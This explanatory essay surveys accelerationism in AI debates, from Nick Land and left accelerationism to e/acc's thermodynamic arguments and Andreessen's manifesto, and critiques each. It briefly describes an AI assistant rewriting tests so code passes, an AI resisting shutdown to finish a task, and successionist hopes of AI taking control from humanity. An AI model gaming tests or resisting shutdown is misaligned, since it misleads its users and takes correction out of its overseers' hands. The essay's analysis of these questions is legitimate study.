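# Varieties of Accelerationism, from e/acc to Defensive Acceleration

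## What does accelerationism mean in debates about AI?

Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological change. In debates about artificial intelligence, the word covers several positions whose holders agree on little else. Some want to speed up AI because they expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer. Others want to speed up only the technologies that help people defend themselves, and a few would be content for AI to replace humanity. Earlier writers used the word to mean intensifying capitalism, which causes some of the confusion in current debates.

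A few terms come up constantly in these debates. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A small example is a programming assistant that rewrites a set of tests when its user wants the software to pass them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A model has open weights if its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

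### Nick Land and the older meaning

Nick Land, an English philosopher, gave the older meaning its best-known form. In the spring of 1994, while teaching at the University of Warwick, he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at the Virtual Futures conference. The audience included academics, artists, hackers and DJs, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

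Land's *Meltdown* is closer to science fiction than to argument. It tells a story in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth. Trade and technology speed each other up until social order crumbles, markets begin to manufacture intelligence, and governments try to regain control. In Land's account, capital keeps its human features only while it is underdeveloped. After that, human beings are an obstacle, and Land predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

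The story rests on a feedback loop, which Land described more soberly in 2017 in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. In his account, commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each stimulates the other without limit. Many models of complex systems instead assume a tendency to settle, as when a thermostat switches the heating off once a room is warm. Land calls the loop's effect on everything nearby deterritorialization, a term he borrows from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It means roughly that people, goods and customs come loose from the places and rules that used to hold them.

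In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further, and leaned towards pushing. Land quotes the passage in "Meltdown" but drops the socialist hopes behind it and makes artificial intelligence the end point of the process. Markets already do some of what an intelligence does, since they process information and direct resources with nobody in charge, and computers let them do so with fewer and fewer people. Land therefore sees capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process that human purposes do not govern.

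Land is an odd ancestor for a movement of engineers and investors, because in his account nobody decides to accelerate anything. The process also uses up the people who believe they control it.

In "Meltdown", Land lists the thresholds at which the process tightens: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so the series converges on 2012. No meltdown came that year. Land may never have meant the dates as a forecast, and they aren't evidence either way, because a series of halving gaps converges on some year whatever happens in the world.

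Land later moved to the political right. According to The New World, he and the blogger Curtis Yarvin expressed contempt for egalitarianism and for what they called "the Cathedral", meaning the universities, media, non-profits and officials that in their view obstruct the singularity.

### The left-wing version, and the violent one

The British theorist Benjamin Noys introduced "accelerationism" in a 2010 book as a label for a tendency he disliked in French philosophy after 1968, though the novelist Roger Zelazny had already used the noun in *Lord of Light* (1967). In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the term for their own programme in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published by Critical Legal Thinking.

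Srnicek and Williams agree with Land that capitalism develops technology quickly, but not that it takes technology in interesting directions. They write that Land confuses speed with acceleration. Capitalism, in their view, moves fast within fixed limits set by profit, whereas acceleration includes a choice of direction. As evidence, they note that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that capitalism would cut the working day to about three hours, but work instead spread into the rest of life. They also point to patent wars and a stream of consumer gadgets, each slightly better than the last.

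Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted capitalism's infrastructure "repurposed towards common ends" rather than destroyed, with economic planning and less work for everyone. Their example of the right attitude was Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt in the early 1970s to manage an economy with computers. They conceded that Cybersyn failed, and blamed the political and technical constraints of its time. Their 2015 book, *Inventing the Future*, made full automation an explicit demand. They insisted throughout that technology is necessary but never sufficient, because it does nothing for equality unless a political movement takes control of it.

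The complaint about gadgets looks weak now, given what private companies have since built in AI, but the complaint about direction holds up better. Buterin and Andreessen, neither of whom is a socialist, disagree over much the same question of whether speed is worth anything when nobody chooses where it leads.

Left accelerationism has mostly disappeared as a movement. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds very few people still willing to claim the position, and he thinks the right-wing strain has proved stronger. Noys has opposed accelerationism from the beginning, so his account is not neutral, but former adherents have made little effort to contradict him.

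Noys also finds the word in use in the technology industry and on the violent far right. On the far right, it means provoking racial conflict so that the existing order collapses. Attackers who use it this way choose targets that offend their idea of racial purity, and spread their cause through manifestos and livestreamed video. Noys groups them with Land, but advocates of faster AI, who want laboratories to build things, share only the word with them.

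### How effective accelerationism began, and what followed

In May 2022, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors launched it that month. The first responses were mixed. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that several users asked what it was and that the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

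The name e/acc is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank an AI catastrophe among the worst dangers of the century, and the founders of e/acc were tired of hearing about it. In an online conversation in March 2023 (transcript at diyhpl.us, 2023), Beff Jezos says he came from physics and got to know a few other anonymous users who liked to talk about the meaning of life. He says they bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and a "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control how others live.

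*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a statement of principles published on 10 July 2022, derives the case for speed from thermodynamics and natural selection. In a footnote, Beff credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and e/acc's name for its goal, the technocapital singularity, is also Land's. Land described the singularity as a disaster, with some relish, while the founders of e/acc have faith in it. Forbes reported in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

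Few people outside technology circles paid attention to effective accelerationism (e/acc) until the autumn of 2023. That October, Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which ran to about 5,200 words. As Meyer (2023) notes in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, he had already published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June. Vice identified e/acc as the obscure online ideology behind the manifesto.

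On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within a week. Fortune (2023) presented the affair as a contest between accelerationists and "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. It traced the conflict to the founders' decision to put a non-profit board, with a mission to benefit humanity, in charge of a commercial subsidiary. Andreessen saw the affair the same way and posted "E/acc!" that Saturday. The board, however, said it dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with its members. The episode is therefore better evidence that onlookers had begun to sort themselves into camps than that people inside the company disagreed about how fast to develop AI. It did make "e/acc" famous. *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, dates the term's arrival in the mainstream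 to Altman's removal and return, and regards both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on what the industry wanted to do anyway.

Later that month, Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen with an essay called "My techno-optimism". Buterin agreed with him about most technologies but made an exception for AI.

By autumn 2026, the sides in the debate were no longer the same as in 2023. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman, the supposed accelerationist of 2023, said he agreed, and Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, posted "Dario is right". ANI (September 2026) reported both responses in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. President Donald Trump rejected the idea and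 promised at the end of the month never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*.

### Four positions and the questions that divide them

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022, uses physics, evolution and markets to argue for faster AI development. Its founders want companies to be free to compete and experiment without central control, and some of them do not mind if intelligence eventually leaves the human body behind.

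Market techno-optimism is Andreessen's view that free markets and technology together solve material problems, and that slowing AI causes preventable deaths. Someone can hold it as a claim about medicine and economic growth, without any theory of the universe.

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power, and to be careful with the rest. He wants more technologies like vaccines and secure software, and the most caution with superintelligence.

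Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. Some think that machines could have more valuable lives than people, while others regard the replacement as a further step in evolution and see no reason to resist it.

One person can hold parts of several of these positions. Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist, which places him at least partly among the successionists. Two neighbouring groups also overlap with more than one position. Progress studies is a loose community of researchers and writers who ask why science and living standards advance and how to make them advance faster. Its members often sound like market techno-optimists, but many of them care as much about housing or clinical trials as about AI, and some take existential risk seriously. Advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to publish their models' weights, can argue from free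 competition, as Andreessen would, or from the danger of a few companies holding all the power, which is closer to Buterin's concern. These two arguments lead to different conclusions if an open model turns out to help attackers more than defenders.

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about what AI will be able to do and how soon. Someone who expects a useful tool on the scale of electricity can favour speed for ordinary economic reasons. For someone who expects superintelligence within a decade, speed could do much more good or much more harm, and the usually good record of past technology is a weaker reason for confidence, because no earlier technology could outthink its makers.

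People who agree about AI's capabilities still disagree about its risks. Some worry most about misalignment, others about a single government or company controlling the best systems, and others about terrorists using AI to learn how to make biological weapons. Many accelerationists worry most that regulation will prevent AI's benefits. A policy that reduces one of these dangers may well increase another. For example, strict licensing of AI developers might keep dangerous models away from terrorists but leave a few firms in control of the technology.

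The value of speed is a separate question. If AI will cure diseases, then each year of delay means preventable deaths, and their number depends on how much AI would actually speed up medicine. Those deaths have to be weighed against how much a year of preparation would improve safety. Two people can agree on every fact about medicine and still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the extra year would do nothing for safety and the other thinks it would halve the chance of a catastrophe.

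The camps also differ on human replacement, in their values as well as their forecasts. Extinction is the extreme case. Some writers favour a handover, which means giving AI systems lasting control over the future whether or not humans survive. Someone can welcome a handover and still want humans to live on in comfort, or oppose one without expecting AI to kill anyone.

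## What does effective accelerationism claim, and does its physics support it?

Effective accelerationism claims that the laws of physics favour larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should help bring them about sooner. Beff Jezos and bayeslord made the case in their notes of July 2022, which go from the origin of life to the settlement of space in a few dozen bullet points. Part of the physics is respectable, but it supports far less than they claim. Their last step, from what the universe tends to do to what people should do, isn't physics.

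### Guillaume Verdon and Extropic

Guillaume Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, has a doctorate from the University of Waterloo. He led research on quantum machine learning at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, according to his Deep Tech Week speaker biography, *Gil Verdon*. He then founded Extropic, which designs computer chips for AI. The company had raised $14.1 million by December 2023, according to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) in the sympathetic newsletter Turing Church.

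Extropic wants to run generative AI on what it calls out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress the random jitter of electrons. Generative AI needs randomness because a model's output is sampled at random, with some options more likely than others, so Extropic's engineers hope to get that randomness directly from the jitter. The Deep Tech Week biography describes the chips as heading to market in late 2025, but it is promotional and isn't evidence of how well they work. Although the company and the movement share a vocabulary, a good chip would not be evidence for the philosophy. Verdon would profit from faster AI, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

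### Do the laws of physics favour whatever burns more energy?

The first tenets concern life. Living things use up free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in sugar. They release waste heat, which raises the entropy, or roughly the disorder, of their surroundings, a process physicists call dissipation. According to Beff's notes, life began through "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to capture energy and so to preserve and copy itself. The notes credit the idea to the physicist Jeremy England and conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency. Verdon put it more grandly in a post on X, quoted at the start of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), calling e/acc "the conduit for the thermodynamic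 god that created us."

*Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) lays the groundwork for England's argument, starting from irreversibility. Any biologist would notice if a film of a bacterium dividing were played backwards, because two bacteria practically never turn back into one bacterium and some food. Physicists already knew that the more likely a microscopic process is to run forwards than backwards, the more entropy it adds to its surroundings. England extended this rule to conditions that an observer can recognise, such as "one healthy bacterium" and "two healthy bacteria".

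Let g be the rate at which a replicator copies itself, and δ the rate at which a new copy falls back into exactly the ingredients that went into it. In a short time dt, the copying has probability g dt and the falling back has probability δ dt. The ratio of the two measures how one-sided replication is, and England's result is

Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δs_tot is the total entropy that the making of one copy produces. It consists of the heat released, divided by the temperature, plus the change in entropy inside the system. If a replicator copies itself 100 times as fast as it decays, each copy must produce at least ln 100, or about 4.6, units of entropy. At 1,000 times as fast, the minimum is about 6.9.

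England applied the bound to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to fall apart. The reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10, which is close to the minimum. Because DNA lasts tens of millions of years, it would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole to copy itself as fast by the same reaction, which is more than the reaction can supply.

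England's inequality sets a minimum on the energy a replicator must dissipate. A car needs some minimum of fuel to cross a mountain pass, but the car that burns the most doesn't necessarily cross first. A replicator that dissipates barely more than the minimum satisfies the inequality just as well as one that dissipates far more, and the inequality doesn't imply that either will tend to increase its dissipation.

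Verdon could fairly answer that England does connect heat with growth. Rearranged, the inequality sets a ceiling on net growth:

g_max − δ = δ(e^Δs_tot − 1)

Of two equally durable and equally organised replicators, the one that releases more heat could therefore grow faster. This is the closest England's paper comes to the e/acc claim. But the result only limits how fast a replicator can grow, and doesn't show that it will grow that fast. England also points out that a replicator can raise this limit for the same amount of heat by being simpler and wearing out sooner, which is awkward for people who expect thermodynamics to favour greater and smarter civilisations.

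The bound also doesn't determine how fast replication happens, because it constrains only the ratio of g to δ. Suppose one replicator makes 2 copies an hour and decays at a rate of 1 an hour, while another makes 200 and decays at a rate of 100. The bound is the same for both, ln 2 or about 0.69, yet the second has a hundred times the net growth. Critics of e/acc often make the more general point that thermodynamics determines which way a process can go, while kinetics determines how fast. Burning petrol vapour in air releases a great deal of energy, for example, but the mixture can sit for a long time without igniting if there is no spark.

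The bound itself is now in some doubt. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) accepts England's general method but rejects its application to replicators. He extends the bound from one replicator to a population of n and finds a minimum entropy per copy of ln(g/δ) + ln n. Since n has no upper limit, no finite amount of entropy would be enough. He concludes that no real replicator can both multiply and revert to its original ingredients at constant rates per individual.

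Real replicators decay into something other than what they were made from. When bacteria die, they leave waste behind rather than the sugar and oxygen that went into them. Dying is a separate process from dividing, with its own chemistry, so no law ties the two rates together. In the preprint of his paper, England (2012) estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat, but he took as his decay rate the chance that all its protein bonds would break at once. Kolchinsky instead uses the rate at which the bacteria actually die, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. The minimum then falls to 7.6 units, less than the cell releases by splitting one molecule of its chemical fuel, ATP. England estimated that a division produces about 330 billion units, so the minimum puts no practical constraint on how much a living thing must dissipate.

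England developed dissipative adaptation in later papers about matter that an outside source of energy keeps driving, as sunlight drives the surface of the Earth. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in the theory's formula, which compares how likely two outcomes are. Dissipation is one of four factors in that comparison. An outcome is also likelier if it lies closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system could more easily return from it to its starting state, and if the paths that lead to it all dissipate about the same amount. So the outcome that dissipates more is likelier only if the other factors are equal, and few of them are when the two outcomes are a living thing and a heap of its ingredients.

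The essay then applies the formula to a tree and its soil, sealed so that only light and heat can pass. The sunlight ends up as heat whether the tree is there or not, and rotting wood is closer to equilibrium than a living tree, so the formula, if anything, favours the bare soil. Similarly, lifeless Mercury receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight as the Earth does. These comparisons are crude, since a forest reflects less light than sand does, but an effect described as "exponential" should show up even in crude comparisons. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the formula's conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy.

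England seems never to have commented publicly on effective accelerationism, but he was cautious about his own idea. In a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong essay, he wrote that dissipative adaptation should by then seem "too simple an idea to be true" and that the reality was more complicated. Even Turing Church, which favors aligning with the will of the universe, expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

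### From bacteria to capitalism

The next tenets extend the principle to intelligent animals, companies, states and civilisation. A species adapts over many generations, while an intelligent animal adapts within its lifetime by noticing patterns that help it find resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete with one another. Civilisation is a still larger organism that sends resources to the members useful to it. Like Land, Beff considers capitalism a form of intelligence, because it keeps rearranging civilisation to capture more energy.

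The argument is partly right, since badly run companies do lose resources to better ones. But its steps are analogies, and England's mathematics doesn't carry over. His replicators copy themselves and fall apart at definite rates, g and δ. A company doesn't reproduce in that sense, and it would be hard to say what either rate would be.

The argument also relies heavily on using "energy" and "utility" interchangeably, so that a statement about heat can pass for one about human benefit. In the first tenet, matter already extracts "energy and utility" from its environment. Free energy is a physical quantity measured in joules. Utility is an economist's term for how much someone wants something, and markets respond to it only when that person can pay. A diabetic without money would get a great deal of utility from insulin but adds nothing to market demand for it.

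The notes say that consciousness, too, appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. Verdon uses this to answer the worry that AI might fill the universe with intelligent machines that feel nothing, writing that such "zombies" would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. But England's equations don't connect consciousness with energy, and the notes give no other reason to think that feeling makes a machine more efficient.

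### Variance and Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord support their case for free competition by citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how much fitness differs among its members.

Fisher's own claim is narrower. Fitness means expected offspring, and the theorem concerns only the change in average fitness that natural selection causes directly, with the environment held constant. That change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that parents pass on reliably. If fitness is measured as offspring per generation, this variance is divided by average fitness. Differences due to luck contribute nothing. Mutation and a changing environment can lower average fitness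 while selection raises it.

Suppose half the members of a population have a fitness of 1.0 and half a fitness of 1.2, and all of them breed true. The average fitness is 1.1 and each type lies 0.1 from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The theorem gives a rise in average fitness of 0.01 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. Counting the offspring directly gives the same answer, since the fitter type's share grows from 50% to 54.5% and the new average is 1.109. If selection continues, the population develops as follows.

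| Generation | Share of the fitter type | Average fitness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 1.109 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 86.1% | 1.172 | 0.0048 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 1.195 | 0.0010 |

Selection improves the population's fit to its environment, but it uses up the variance that made the improvement possible. By the twentieth generation the average has almost stopped rising. If the environment then changed so that the two types swapped fitnesses, the average would drop to about 1.005, well below where it began. So Verdon is right that variety protects against change. But competition alone uses up that variety, and it takes new mutations, or new companies in an economy, to replace it. A market that settles on one winner has the same problem as the population in the last row, and a government that breaks up a monopoly may be adding variance.

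The theorem also doesn't imply that greater fitness is desirable. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are fitter in a hospital than susceptible ones, so average bacterial fitness rises as they spread through the ward.

Verdon still bases his argument on variance. In July 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, that "doomers are trying to kill variance in general so that they have more control." He said free markets send out many explorers at once, and that a society that stopped exploring would only exploit what it already had. He compared his opponents to someone who sees a water bottle at the edge of a table and can't bear not knowing whether it will fall.

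The comparison works for most technologies but not for the case his opponents have in mind. Selection needs a population in which some members fail and others carry on. When a thousand start-ups try a thousand ideas, 900 can go bankrupt and the economy can build on the rest. An existential catastrophe would happen to the only civilisation available, leaving nothing to select from. Someone who thinks AI could never cause such a catastrophe can ignore this objection, but Fisher's theorem doesn't bear on whether AI could.

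### Must central control fail?

The notes give several reasons why "technocratic control" can't work. Regulators rely on simple models that follow the consequences of a rule for only a step or two, while a society is a chaotic system that they can only partly observe. Total surveillance wouldn't help, because regulators would still need models that a human could understand. Hierarchies are fragile, since corruption at the top affects everything below and information degrades on its way up. Planners also like to suppress variety because doing so makes their work easier. As an alternative, Verdon mentions an archipelago of "network states", which would have different rules and compete for members and money.

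Much of this is an old argument and a good one. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. This is a strong argument against anyone who wants to set every price or direct all research, but a much weaker one against a rule that forbids a few things, because setting a speed limit doesn't require a model of the traffic. The World Health Organization ran its smallpox campaign centrally and had eradicated the disease by 1980 without predicting each infection.

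If chaos prevents anyone from foreseeing the effects of a regulation, it also prevents anyone from foreseeing the effects of releasing a powerful new technology quickly. Yet Verdon and bayeslord forecast in their notes where the whole process will end up. They admit this uncertainty when they describe e/acc as having "faith" in the process.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism's argument ends with a duty to follow the "will of the universe", which Beff's notes describe as a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations, whether or not they are biological.

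The obvious objection is that facts about what happens don't settle what ought to happen. Philosophers trace it to David Hume and often call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. The LessWrong essay notes that natural causes once killed a large share of children before they grew up, and nobody regards that as a reason to let it continue. A reader commenting on the notes made the same point with the example of a doctor who could cure a woman's cancer but prefers to explain how her body will feed the soil. Even if England's physics proved everything Verdon wants, someone could accept it all and still ask why they should help.

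One e/acc reply is that selection works on values as well as genes. Cultures that value growth will outlast the others, so people's moral beliefs will eventually match what the universe favours. This prediction may be partly right, but the same argument would justify any values that won, including those of a conqueror who killed everyone who disagreed with him.

In the interview with Hsu, Verdon also replies that his opponents argue in words while he argues in quantities. When rationalists ask whether he is trying to maximise suffering, he asks what suffering is, because from the standpoint of physics "it's not even an objective thing". He prefers to measure a civilisation's progress by the free energy it captures. Free energy is easier to measure than suffering, but that doesn't make it a complete measure of progress. Verdon also departs from it a few minutes later, when he urges people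 not to "cause unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. That aim is sensible, but free energy gives him no reason to hold it.

His defenders do something similar. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong post, argues that he would not accept a murderous AI, because he thinks a world with less consciousness has less value. That is a respectable moral view, but it doesn't come from thermodynamics. According to the same post, the real disagreement is about whether markets tend to align AI with what people want, a question evidence could bear on.

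### If progress is inevitable, why hurry it?

Verdon told Hsu that technological progress follows inevitably from the second law of thermodynamics, and that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". That makes it odd to found a movement to speed progress up, and odder to worry that regulators might prevent it. The LessWrong essay illustrates the problem with a passenger thrown from an aeroplane, who doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. If people have a choice about acceleration, the law behind it can't be very strict.

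The sensible version of the claim is that the direction is fixed but the pace isn't. Verdon says something close to this when he argues that people can still avoid self-defeating choices along the way. But then the case for going faster has to rest on the benefits and harms of speed, and the second law no longer supports it.

He also believes that expectations shape events, which he calls "hyperstition". People who are obsessed with AI catastrophe make it more likely, he says, much as researchers who study the worst possible viruses may end up leaking one. The virus example has some force, since making a dangerous thing in order to study it does create a danger. It is less clear how writing about a risk, or asking for a law against it, would cause the disaster, and engineers who worried about aeroplane crashes made flying safer. Hyperstition also doesn't fit well with inevitability, because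 if pessimists can change the future by worrying about it, the future isn't settled.

A more practical worry is that the movement slows down what it wants to speed up. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), argued that contempt for so much of society would turn people against the politics of growth. Nobody has measured whether e/acc had that effect.

### What Verdon argues in 2026

By 2026 Verdon put more weight on who controls AI than he had in the original notes. He debated the subject with Vitalik Buterin that spring in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). He also told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because an organisation or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He therefore wants AI to spread as widely as possible, and he supports open-source models as an imperfect way to achieve this. His argument doesn't depend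 on thermodynamics, and people unfamiliar with Jeremy England's work hold the same view for political reasons.

On misalignment, he says doomers imagine AI systems as greedy and suspicious because evolution made humans that way, whereas current systems have little or no interest in surviving. They are "literally stateless machines" that start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He grants that this could change, and adds that humans who threaten to unplug AI or bomb data centres would then give it a reason to fight. But earlier in the same conversation he says that AI systems are acquiring persistence, and his argument weakens as they do. It also assumes that a machine would protect itself only if it valued survival for its own sake, but a system with almost any long task has some reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

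Verdon has also restated the goal, telling Hsu that he is trying to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning roughly how long it holds together, machines included. This is a better goal than burning free energy and much closer to what his opponents want. It also makes extinction the worst possible outcome by his own measure, at least if no machine successor survives. Whether faster AI lengthens or shortens that time depends on how dangerous the systems are and what they can do for people, which physics can't settle in advance.

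## What does market techno-optimism claim about AI?

Market techno-optimism claims that AI will make nearly everyone richer and healthier if governments leave it to free markets. Marc Andreessen supports much the same policy as Verdon but does not base it on thermodynamics. Much of his case is ordinary economics, and some of it is right. His weakest claim is that wages and jobs will hold up however capable the machines become.

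### The argument of the manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote a long run of short statements, many of which begin "We believe". Without the slogans, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Growth is the source of human welfare.
2. Growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going.
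3. Free markets direct technology better than planners do, because the knowledge that matters is spread among buyers and sellers.
4. Intelligence drives technology, and AI is a "universal problem solver" that adds to it.
5. People should therefore speed AI up deliberately and let markets direct it. Slowing it costs lives, which Andreessen calls a form of murder.

The first premise has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one, which Andreessen quotes from the economist Paul Collier, is that growth is not a cure-all but its absence is a "kill-all". This is easy to accept. Andreessen's own version, that everything good is downstream of growth, is harder to believe because Costa Ricans live at least as long as Americans on about a fifth of the income.

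The second premise leaves out buildings, machines and education, which economists normally count among the sources of growth. The conclusion still holds, because without better technology each additional machine adds less than the one before. New ideas come from people, so a shrinking population will produce fewer of them unless something else helps with the research. This may be the essay's best argument for AI, though Andreessen doesn't spell it out.

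His own examples weaken the third premise. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, the internet and nuclear power, but foundations and governments paid for the early work on all three. He also praises President Nixon's Project Independence, a highly centralized government plan to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Hayek's point about prices still stands, but the examples suggest that markets are better at making inventions cheap and common than at paying for the uncertain early work.

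One objection to calling AI a universal problem solver is that many problems persist after someone has found a solution. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, yet measles killed more than 100,000 people in 2023. AI could help deliver vaccines, but a shortage of intelligence was not the main obstacle to preventing those deaths.

### Land's machine, with a new owner

Andreessen borrows the term "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land. He uses it for a cycle in which falling prices leave buyers with money to spend on other things, and entrepreneurs invent new things to sell them. Land described a similar cycle and expected it to eliminate humanity, but Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

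Andreessen argues that everyone who buys things gains when prices fall. That has mostly been true for the last two centuries. But the market economy has so far depended on human workers and customers, and he doesn't explain why it would keep benefiting people once it no longer did. If AI systems did most of the work, and AI companies bought most of the output in the form of chips and power stations, the economy could grow quickly while little of the growth reached anyone else. He simply states that people will always be the masters of technology, and adds elsewhere that AI has no wants of its own.

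Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of "patron saints", which opens with Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who wrote the e/acc notes. It also includes Land, the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who became a Fascist, and the fictional character John Galt. But Andreessen differs from the founders of e/acc, who don't insist on a biological future. He wants a thousand times more energy so that people can live better, and he hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more.

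### Who keeps the gains?

Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it creates and that the other 98% goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic.

The figure comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and another of the patron saints. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the social returns. A 2004 version put the share at 2.2% for American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gains at first, and that competition reduces this extra profit by about 20% a year. If an invention saves the economy $100 million a year, its inventor keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $750,000 in the eleventh.

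Nordhaus's calculation leaves out harms, because it compares profits with measured gains in productivity. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and its makers kept only part of that benefit, but it also poisoned children, which the calculation doesn't count. His finding may even be a reason to worry about risky technology. A company that receives 2% of the benefits of its product may also pay for only a small part of the damage, in which case it will take risks the public wouldn't.

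Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over half a century and a whole economy, in which competitors usually copied good ideas before long. Two or three companies that controlled the best AI might keep far more than 2% of the value. Andreessen lists monopolies among his enemies and writes that markets prevent them, but the estimate can't show that markets will prevent them in AI. It also doesn't show who gets the other 98%. Most of that reaches people as lower prices, which help people with income to spend.

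### What comparative advantage guarantees

Andreessen's boldest claim is about wages and jobs. He writes that comparative advantage in a free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology." The idea of comparative advantage comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 60 reports or answer 60 letters from customers, while a clerk can write one report or answer six letters. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up a whole report for each letter it answers, while the clerk gives up only a sixth of a report. If the clerk answers six letters, the AI has time to write six more reports, whereas the clerk would have written only one. If the AI's owner pays the clerk anything worth between one and six reports for answering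 those letters, both are better off.

This works however good the AI becomes, as long as the clerk's disadvantage is smaller at some tasks than at others. But the clerk's hour saves only six minutes of the AI's time, so no employer will pay the clerk more than a tenth of the price of an AI hour.

| Price of an AI hour | Highest hourly wage for the clerk | Price of a report | Hours of work to pay $1,000 in rent |
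|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $3.33 | 50 |
| $10 | $1 | 17 cents | 1,000 |
| $1 | 10 cents | 1.7 cents | 10,000 |

In the second row, the clerk can't pay the rent even by working all of the roughly 730 hours in a month, although the clerk's comparative advantage is the same as in the first row.

Andreessen would say that prices have fallen too, and that a fall in prices is as good as a raise. He is partly right, since an hour's wage buys six reports in every row. But the clerk also has to pay for housing and food, which depend on land and energy. AI companies want land and energy too, so housing and food prices could stay where they are or rise.

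The example assumes that employers can rent as many AI hours as they like. If chips and electricity remain scarce, AI hours will stay expensive, and so will the human work that saves them. The example also leaves out work that AI can't do, or that customers prefer to get from a person, such as nursing or live music. Wages for that work could rise as everyone else gets richer. So whether people earn a decent living depends on how scarce AI stays and how much it can't do, neither of which can be determined from Ricardo's theorem.

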